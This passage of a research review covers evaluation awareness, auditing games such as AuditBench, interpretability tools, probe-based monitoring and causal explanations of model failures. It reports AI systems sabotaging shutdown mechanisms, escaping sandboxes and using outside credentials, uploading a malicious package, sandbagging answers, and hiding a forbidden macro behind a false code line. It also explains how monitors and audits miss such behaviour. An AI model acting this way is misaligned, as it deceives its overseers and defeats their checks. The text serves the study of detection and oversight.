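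Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts from nine alignment evaluations. Six had shown almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, measured awareness, both stated and unstated, fell steadily as the steering got stronger. If bad behaviour rises as awareness falls, the original good score depended partly on the model recognising the test. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had seen such behaviour in its own tests of Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

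But steering can change behaviour for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, reports an experiment in which researchers steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B along the direction that separates tests from deployment. Behaviour changed on three tasks, and random control vectors matched to the real one reproduced none of the changes. Steering at the same strength also made the model modestly less accurate on general tasks. An auditor who sees more bad behaviour after steering should therefore check for lost ability too, since an impaired model may break rules by mistake.

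A model can also mistake real use for a test, and this may make its behaviour worse. During one of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic found that there was clear evidence it was on the real internet. This mistake is dangerous in a model that is less careful in tests because it treats the consequences as unreal, whereas a model that is more careful in tests is dangerous in real use when it does not believe it is being tested.

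### The case of Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

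Anthropic also looked for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

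cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair complaint. The choice that the judge linked to awareness might be a refusal to do something harmful, or it might be a harmless remark that the scenario looks artificial. A reader who wants to adjust the safety results for awareness needs to know which.

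Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement could be real, or Mythos 5.2 could be better at recognising the test. Awareness probably doesn't explain all the differences between models, because Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same awareness rates in the audit, 36% and 35%, but Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of scenarios. However, the awareness rates come from a different test, so repeating the sandbox scenarios with awareness suppressed would be a more direct check.

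### Written reasoning as a weaker substitute

Reading the chain of thought takes far less work than describing activations, and it has exposed a lot of bad behaviour. But it works only while the text reflects the process that produces the answer. The Decoder describes several signs of trouble in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" appeared far more often than in normal English, and their meanings shifted and were hard to interpret. In one case a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. A reader could still catch that by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

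During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade them and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its code. Its written reasoning gave no sign of deception and did not mention a grader, but descriptions of its activations referred to the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". These descriptions can be wrong, so the false line in the code is better evidence of deception than they are.

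Anthropic also found Mythos 5's written reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 states that the model was better than its predecessors at concealment in several evaluations, especially when its reasoning was hidden from oversight. Anthropic judged this ability still low enough in absolute terms to support its claim that it would detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi, who regularly reviews system cards, agreed for now.

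The finding about hidden reasoning suggests that reading the chain of thought still makes concealment harder. The decline is also not uniform. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected well what it then did, but noted some concerning hints about evaluation awareness. Written reasoning remains useful evidence of what a model is doing, but a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

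### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can also try to remove the signs that a prompt is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations so that they looked more like real requests. One original was a multiple-choice chemistry question about an "unknown organic compound". In the new version, a chemist writes that they have just made something in the lab, pastes in the same measurements, and asks which of four compounds fits. The researchers spot-checked the new prompts to make sure the task had not changed.

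Measured awareness in Opus 4.6 was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rewriting left the system prompts unchanged because some tests depend on the tool descriptions in them, and these prompts may contain clues of their own. The experiment also did not measure whether the model behaved differently, so it does not give an Evaluation Differential.

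Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a fuller procedure that needs only queries. An auditor writes versions of each task that resemble ordinary use, asks people to guess which version is which, and runs the same model on both. The auditor then removes suspicious details one at a time to see which ones change the result. This can reveal that the model's behaviour depends on context unrelated to tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found that a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question.

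Some tasks, such as puzzles written for a competition, exist only as tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave claims about behaviour in use undetermined in such cases. Even where a realistic version exists, the model may be able to tell it from a real request when people can't, because the model may respond to details that people overlook. The evaluator therefore needs to check whether rewriting the test stopped the model from recognising it. The model's own statements are a poor guide for a model like Opus 4.6, which didn't mention being tested on most of the evaluations where its activations suggested recognition. Reading internals can therefore help evaluators write better behavioural tests.

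## Whether looking inside finds more than testing does

Premise 4 of the argument for judging models by results is that present methods for studying internals do no better than tests. The fairest check of this premise so far is the auditing game, in which experimenters train a flaw into a model and give it to investigators who do not know what the flaw is. Ideally, the investigators differ only in their tools. Because the experimenters know the flaw, they can count how often investigators find it with each set of tools. With an ordinary released model, nobody would know how many flaws the investigators had missed.

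### Games with human teams

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games from 2025 with human investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward used to train it. Three teams discovered the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success depended crucially on access to the model's training data. Searching that data is outside-the-box access, so the result is weak evidence for studying activations.

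In the other game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute asked investigators to identify models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Black-box access was not enough. Sandbagging is hard to detect from outputs because a model that can solve 80% of a set of problems but deliberately solves only 50% looks like a weaker model. Testing it on more problems of the same kind would only measure the 50% more precisely.

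Games with people are slow to run, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human investigators with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare tools on many models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

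The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The trained models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to resist. They collected prompts that drew a confession and had another model rewrite the replies to remove it. The milder form of resistance training taught the model to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of resistance training give 56 models.

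The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition and had one extra tool in all but the default. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the extra tools need only control over the text that goes into the model:

- *Prefilling* forces the model to begin its reply with words the investigator chooses.
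- *User sampling* makes the model write the next message from the user instead of a reply.
- *Text completion* drops the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of raw text.

Each also came in a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes varied prompts, runs them all, and gives the investigator the results. The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, an activation oracle, and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. The logit lens decodes an activation from a middle layer as if it were the model's final one, to show which words it makes most likely.

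With chat alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, scaffolded user sampling to 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6%. Without scaffolding, the same three tools did no better than chat. All the white-box tools did worse than the three scaffolded ones, and steering the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%.

These averages come from 896 runs per tool, but runs on the same model tend to agree, so they carry less information than that number suggests. If there are m runs per model and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs are worth about

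n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 16 and a correlation of 0.5, 896 runs are worth about 105. A lead of 22 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

### How training changed the results

Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on models that learned from documents. On those it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs after the milder resistance training and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models that learned from conversations. This makes sense because the tool works partly by recovering training data, and a model trained on documents about its own bad behaviour may reproduce parts of them when someone asks it to continue a document.

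The white-box tools also did best on models that had learned from documents. After the milder resistance training, the five tools averaged 46.9% success on these models, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, success was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger resistance training, the white-box tools lowered the investigator's success rate by an average of 3.5 points on one group and 3.8 on the other. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

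This pattern does not fit the usual argument for white-box auditing, which is that a model can control what it writes more easily than what its activations contain. If so, internal tools should gain an advantage as models get better at hiding things, but in AuditBench they lost the small advantage they had. However, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the milder resistance training, so the tools may suit those models better. Each group also contains only 14 models, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

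### Why useful evidence did not help

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator didn't follow up. One hidden behaviour was writing programs that pass a test by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by picking out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

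Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those. Petri, an existing auditing program that tries out prepared scenarios and summarises the results, lowered overall success to 30.9%. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with only chat. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators with only chat almost never raised. They found some behaviours that Petri had brought out, but missed others that investigators with only chat would normally have found.

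So AuditBench measures a tool together with the agent using it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński et al., 2025) instead compares black-box and white-box ways of extracting a secret without an agent that decides what to try next. That design is better for finding out what a tool can show. AuditBench is closer to a real audit, but its ranking may change with a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5.

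The comparison was also uneven because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle worked on activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the scaffolded black-box tools generated new prompts, which the investigator could direct with a hint. A model that favours Anthropic researchers may show no sign of it in its activations or outputs until someone mentions Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find that behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model, when made to write as a user, invented users who worked at Anthropic. Nobody has reported testing an activation oracle on the same prompts.

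In one case a white-box tool clearly helped. A model trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

### An audit with natural language autoencoders

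AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that turn an activation into a text description and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed these autoencoders and tested them in an auditing game based on the one by Marks and colleagues.

The model under investigation was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The investigator, in this case an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, could easily notice chocolate in a recipe, but to succeed it had to discover that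 the model had learned that such habits were documented biases of reward models and was exploiting them.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, investigators won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of its activations during the reply, and found some that called the behaviour a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. In the earlier game by Bricken and colleagues, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if the autoencoder's training data included the planted documents.

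This is the clearest win for internals in any of the games, but a modest one. Even with the new tool, investigators failed at least 85% of the time and did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits. The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack. Earlier work on this kind of model had found a feature for reward model bias just before the middle of the network, so they trained the autoencoder there. Autoencoders trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through, revealed references to individual biases but not to reward models. The researchers also changed the rules for judging a win to give credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the earlier rules had undervalued. That is reasonable in a game about internals, but it makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

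The autoencoder still raised investigators' success rate when they could search all the training data, but it didn't help when they could search only the first part, which contained the invented study. Investigators limited to that part often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost at once. They did better than investigators with access to all the data, who mostly looked in the later part. An auditor who can read the right documents may therefore gain little from reading activations.

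### Finding flaws in medical models by queries alone

In the games so far, the target was a language model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in much simpler models, which predict how patients will fare after a stroke. They used records from a trial of 19,435 patients to train four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, for each of two outcomes. Each model takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and returns the log-odds of a bad outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the risk.

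Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each of the eight models by adding an error δ to the output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

In one copy, δ is −1 for a subgroup, such as older patients with a certain symptom, so a patient whose risk should be 50% gets a prediction of about 27%. In another, δ reverses the effect of a known risk factor, so a factor that used to raise the log-odds by 0.5 now lowers them by 0.5. In the third, the predicted risk jumps up or down at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began.

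The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could write code to query each model but could not see its internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so by the formula above they count as only 24 independent runs, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the reversals. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, though it had the advantage of being given the kinds of flaw to look for and the list of risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed the three kinds of problem, but did not mention that anyone had planted one.

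No auditor with access to weights searched for the planted flaws, so the result does not show that internals are unnecessary. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two neural networks without planted flaws and asked for the same kind of report, including an equation that imitates the model. The equations reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs with the weights and 94.7% without them. In Liu and Yang's earlier study with simulated networks, a language model with a calculation tool also did equally well with weights or queries, which they attributed to its ability to compute.

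That conclusion may apply only to small models. An auditor can change the stroke model's 25 inputs one at a time and get a precise number back, and most of the planted errors affected at least 6% of patients. The model also cannot behave differently for an auditor. A language model accepts far more inputs, its answers are harder to score, and it may respond differently when a prompt looks like part of an audit.

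The study is also valuable because it included models with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems per run on these, more than on the flawed ones. Of all the reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. On flawed models, the planted flaw was nearly always first on the list. On the others, the first problem could not be confirmed in 11 of the 21 runs that reported any, and someone auditing a real model would not know which kind of list they had.

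### The results together

| Study | Planted flaw | Investigators and tools | Result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden objective | Four human teams | Three teams found it | No direct comparison |
| Taylor and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance | Human teams | Black-box access was not enough | Not black-box access |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best black-box tool, less with every white-box tool | Black-box tools |
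| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, no training data | A hidden objective | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12–15% with a natural language autoencoder, under 3% without | Internals |
| The same, with all training data | The same | The same | The autoencoder raised the success rate | Internals |
| The same, with only the first part of the data | The same | The same | The autoencoder gave no benefit | Searching the data |
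| Liu and Yang | One of three kinds of error in each of 24 medical models | GPT-6 Astra, queries only | 96%, against 100% for a purpose-written program | No comparison on flaws |

Premise 4 does not always hold, because in one game investigators with an internal tool won several times as often as those without it. But it holds for most of the tools in the broadest comparison, and nobody has yet shown that white-box access gives investigators a large, general advantage.

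### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these games use planted flaws. Julian Minder and colleagues have found that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. In their study, an agent that compared activations before and after such training identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. That counts against premise 4, but it may be weak evidence about natural flaws. A flaw that develops over months of varied training could be spread more thinly through the network. Planting also helps black-box tools, as the success of text completion shows, so it is unclear whether they or tools that look inside would do better on natural flaws.

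The investigators also know that there is something to find. In AuditBench they made ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. A developer who acted on every wrong guess would retrain or delay sound models. The stroke study suggests that this could happen often, but no published auditing game has compared how often black-box and white-box tools raise false alarms on sound models.

The black-box tools that did best also work only if the model's bias shows up somewhere in its outputs, such as when it invents users from Anthropic or continues a document about its own bad behaviour. This worked on models trained not to confess in ordinary chat. It might not work on a model also trained to hide the bias in its other outputs, and black-box access was not enough in the games on deliberate underperformance. Some of these tools also require the auditor to prefill a reply or drop the chat format,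 and developers may not allow every outside auditor to do so.

The white-box tools are new, and their ranking may soon be out of date. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claimed that most neurons in large language models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reaction, thezvi calls the work important but partly overstated, and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Even if the estimate is right, researchers could know what most neurons do and still not find a hidden objective. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the failures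 that behavioural methods handle badly.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed in uses other than auditing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on them for much of 2024. In their December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that the team had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt an activation from a given number of active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much the improvements mattered. Although a perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, the team could not say how much error was acceptable for any practical purpose.

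It learned more from tasks with a clear measure of success. One was classification. An ordinary probe reads the activation h directly. A sparse probe reads only a few entries of the autoencoder's list z:

p = σ(Σ_k∈S w_k z_k + b)

where S is a small set of features. If each feature has a clear meaning, a person can check that the classifier depends on sensible ones. The team expected such a classifier to be less easily misled by accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar inputs. For the most part it did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The team still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things it had not expected.

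Part of the problem may be that the features are less definite than their labels suggest. Barez and colleagues list known faults, including features that are never active, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

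These results count against one way of making activations readable, and in favour of a simpler method that doesn't try to explain them. People sometimes cite the results as a defeat for the study of internals, but the ordinary probe that a sparse probe failed to beat also reads activations.

### Probes as cheap monitors

The Astral Codex Ten guide calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique". Its simplicity helps when monitoring a model in use, because the model has already computed the activation and the probe only has to multiply each entry by a weight and add up the results. In Llama 3.3 70B, an activation has 8,192 entries, so a probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 70 billion. Natural language autoencoders take too much computation for constant monitoring.

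A probe's false alarms are a bigger problem than the computation it requires. In the earlier example of deception, 100 of a million responses were deceptive, and a probe that caught 95 of them also flagged about 10,000 honest ones. That is too weak a basis for punishing users or stopping an agent, but the probe can still select responses for a slower check. Suppose a second model reads everything the probe flags, catches 95% of the deceptive responses, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, people are left with about 90 deceptive and 100 honest responses to review, and the second model has had to read only about 1% of the traffic.

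The saving is smaller if both monitors make the same mistakes, for example by reacting to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself. A small model that reads only the text could also do the first check, so a fair test would compare its compute use and errors with the probe's on the same traffic. A probe is most likely to do better if the model's activations contain information that its text does not.

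Monitoring is also easier than auditing. A developer needs labelled examples of the danger to train a probe, and so must already know what the danger is, whereas an investigator in an auditing game has to find out. This may be why simple probes do well at monitoring while much more elaborate methods struggle in the games.

### How two laboratories responded

Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues say the field's useful successes came from very incomplete knowledge of models, and that anything close to complete knowledge still seems far off. They now want each project to have a *proxy task*, a measurable task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones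 only if those fail. They describe this approach as broader than mechanistic interpretability.

Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) uses the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The example also supports the use of internals, since an evaluator who looked only at behaviour would have seen only the 0%. Some of the rise could be a side effect of the steering, though, as with the later audit of Opus 4.6.

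Under the new policy, interpretability researchers agree on a task, measure success, and drop what does not help, as DARPA once required in speech recognition. The policy may have the same drawback as DARPA's. One commenter on the post objected that scientists such as Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that researchers who demand a visible payoff will miss the most important ones. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is mainly about how much time is left, because a complete science of neural networks would be worth waiting for if it arrived before the systems it was needed for. Nanda and colleagues do not say that ambitious work should stop.

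A year later Anthropic announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's. He worries that black-box monitoring will get worse as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a chain of thought, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He concludes that methods for monitoring activations have become more urgent. That follows only if those methods keep working on the models whose text is becoming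 less informative, and AuditBench gives some reason for doubt. However, AuditBench tested auditing rather than monitoring, and its models were much weaker than Mythos 5.2.

He also reports a growing need to investigate bad behaviour that has already happened, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In these cases the transcript shows what the model did, so an investigator does not have to guess what the flaw is or find a prompt that reveals it. The investigator still has to find out why the model did it.

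## Finding the cause of a failure

Program B returns 0 when given the pair 5, 7, so anyone who tests that pair will detect a failure. B fails because it looks up its answers and has no entry for that pair. Unlike someone who has only detected the failure, an engineer who knows the cause can predict that B will fail on every pair outside its list except 0, 0, and that adding 5, 7 to the list will fix only that answer.

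A causal explanation names something that researchers could change, C, and predicts how the rate of the failure F will respond:

effect = P(F | do(C present)) − P(F | do(C absent))

The word "do" means the researcher sets C instead of observing it. C may be an activation, a batch of training examples or a sentence in the prompt. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 8% of long conversations and 2% of short ones. Length might be the cause, or people with harder problems might write more. If a researcher pads the short conversations with harmless text and the rate stays at 2%, length is probably not the cause. An explanation has to pass a test like this, using a change that doesn't simply break the model.

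### Evidence for a cause

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence by the claims each supports. For a model that flatters its users, behavioural evidence shows how often it agrees with false beliefs in a given setting and under a given scoring method. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consequences, for example that people leave the conversation more confident in the false belief. Researchers usually have to test for such consequences on people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the model agrees, and requires both an intervention and tests of rival explanations.

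The name of the last level is a little misleading, because Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept as a cause not only an internal mechanism but also a training signal, a condition in the prompt, or the software around the model. Causal evidence therefore need not come from internals, though in one of their examples it does. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of several open models that seemed to control refusal. When they deleted it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed.

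Changing the prompt can also help find the cause of a failure, as research on shutdown shows. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the models complied. The original result was sound evidence of how the models behaved, but it had not ruled out a simpler cause than self-preservation.

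Developers often have to act before anyone knows the cause of a failure. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues discuss the objection that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They answer that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, disclosure and further investigation, as long as nobody describes the cause as settled. But they want causal evidence for safety cases that must hold under distribution shift.

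In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make the stronger claim that safety also requires knowing how a complex system's parts together produce its behaviour, because nobody can test the system on every input it might meet. Combining explanations of single outputs, such as those from LIME, does not provide that knowledge. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

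The example supports searching for a relevant mechanism. Knowing about one kind of neuron was enough, so the example gives less support to seeking the complete account of a model's organisation that Kästner and Crook want and that Google DeepMind's team has given up as its main goal. An evaluator who happened to think of labels could also have found the mistake by writing one on a piece of paper.

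### A model's wrong account of its own addition

A model asked why it did something can give a wrong explanation, as Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

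The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of more readable features, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, while the other computed only the last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The answer had to be close to 92 and end in 5, which leaves 95. When the researchers swapped the last-digit feature for one belonging to a different pair of digits, the answer changed as this account predicted.

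Claude presumably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately. It may have had no access to the method it used, so its description was not necessarily a lie.

Errors would not easily have exposed the difference. A pupil who forgets to carry answers 85, and so does a model whose estimate is ten too low. An engineer trying to fix the error would want to know which mistake caused it, and the model's own explanation would lead the engineer to the wrong one.

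Lindsey and colleagues said that their attribution graph methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph describes a substitute model that only approximates the original.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should rule over people. When they trained on the same kind of code but had the user in each example ask for insecure code for a class on security, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The code alone therefore did not cause the misbehaviour, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. The researchers learned this by changing the training data, without reading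 any activations.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an internal cause of the misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the models with features that had become more active. They called one a "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less common.

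The researchers increased and decreased the feature's activity, and the behaviour changed accordingly, so the link is more than a correlation. This suggests that training on bad examples in one subject strengthened a character the model had learned from earlier training text, and that the model then answered questions on other subjects in that character too. The feature could also give early warning, since it sometimes became more active before the behavioural test detected any misalignment.

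Fixing the model was simpler than finding the cause. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, even when the examples came from a different subject. The persona account would explain this, since a few examples of good behaviour could bring back the original persona. But a developer could have tried the same fix without a sparse autoencoder, and its success does not prove the persona account.

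The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and the judge marked 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Some of what looks like bad character may therefore come from any unusual training. Comparing the same model with and without steering, scored by the same judge, is less vulnerable to these problems than relying on a single rate.

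### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case a distressed user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word was not the cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in text. The descriptions began mentioning Russian before the word "vodka" appeared and continued to do so until the reply. The team then studied five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have kept representing the user as someone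 who was not a native English speaker.

This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model could lower its training error by inferring the writer's first language from faint clues in the English. They searched the data and found such mismatched pairs.

The explanation is convincing because it accounts for the strange details and led to evidence that anyone with the data could check. The published account does not include the decisive experiment of retraining without the faulty pairs to see whether the switching disappeared. The researchers might also have found the cause without the autoencoder. An engineer who sees Russian answers to English prompts could run a language detector over the training set and list every pair whose two halves are in different languages. Such a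 search is easy for someone who knows what to look for, as in the auditing game where searching the right documents worked best. Here, the researchers got the idea of what to look for from the autoencoder's descriptions.

The descriptions were also useful in a case where the training data offered no obvious explanation. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Someone reading only the transcript might suspect it of hiding the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later looked back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the number. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first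 part of this account by showing that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

### Locating a mechanism without controlling it

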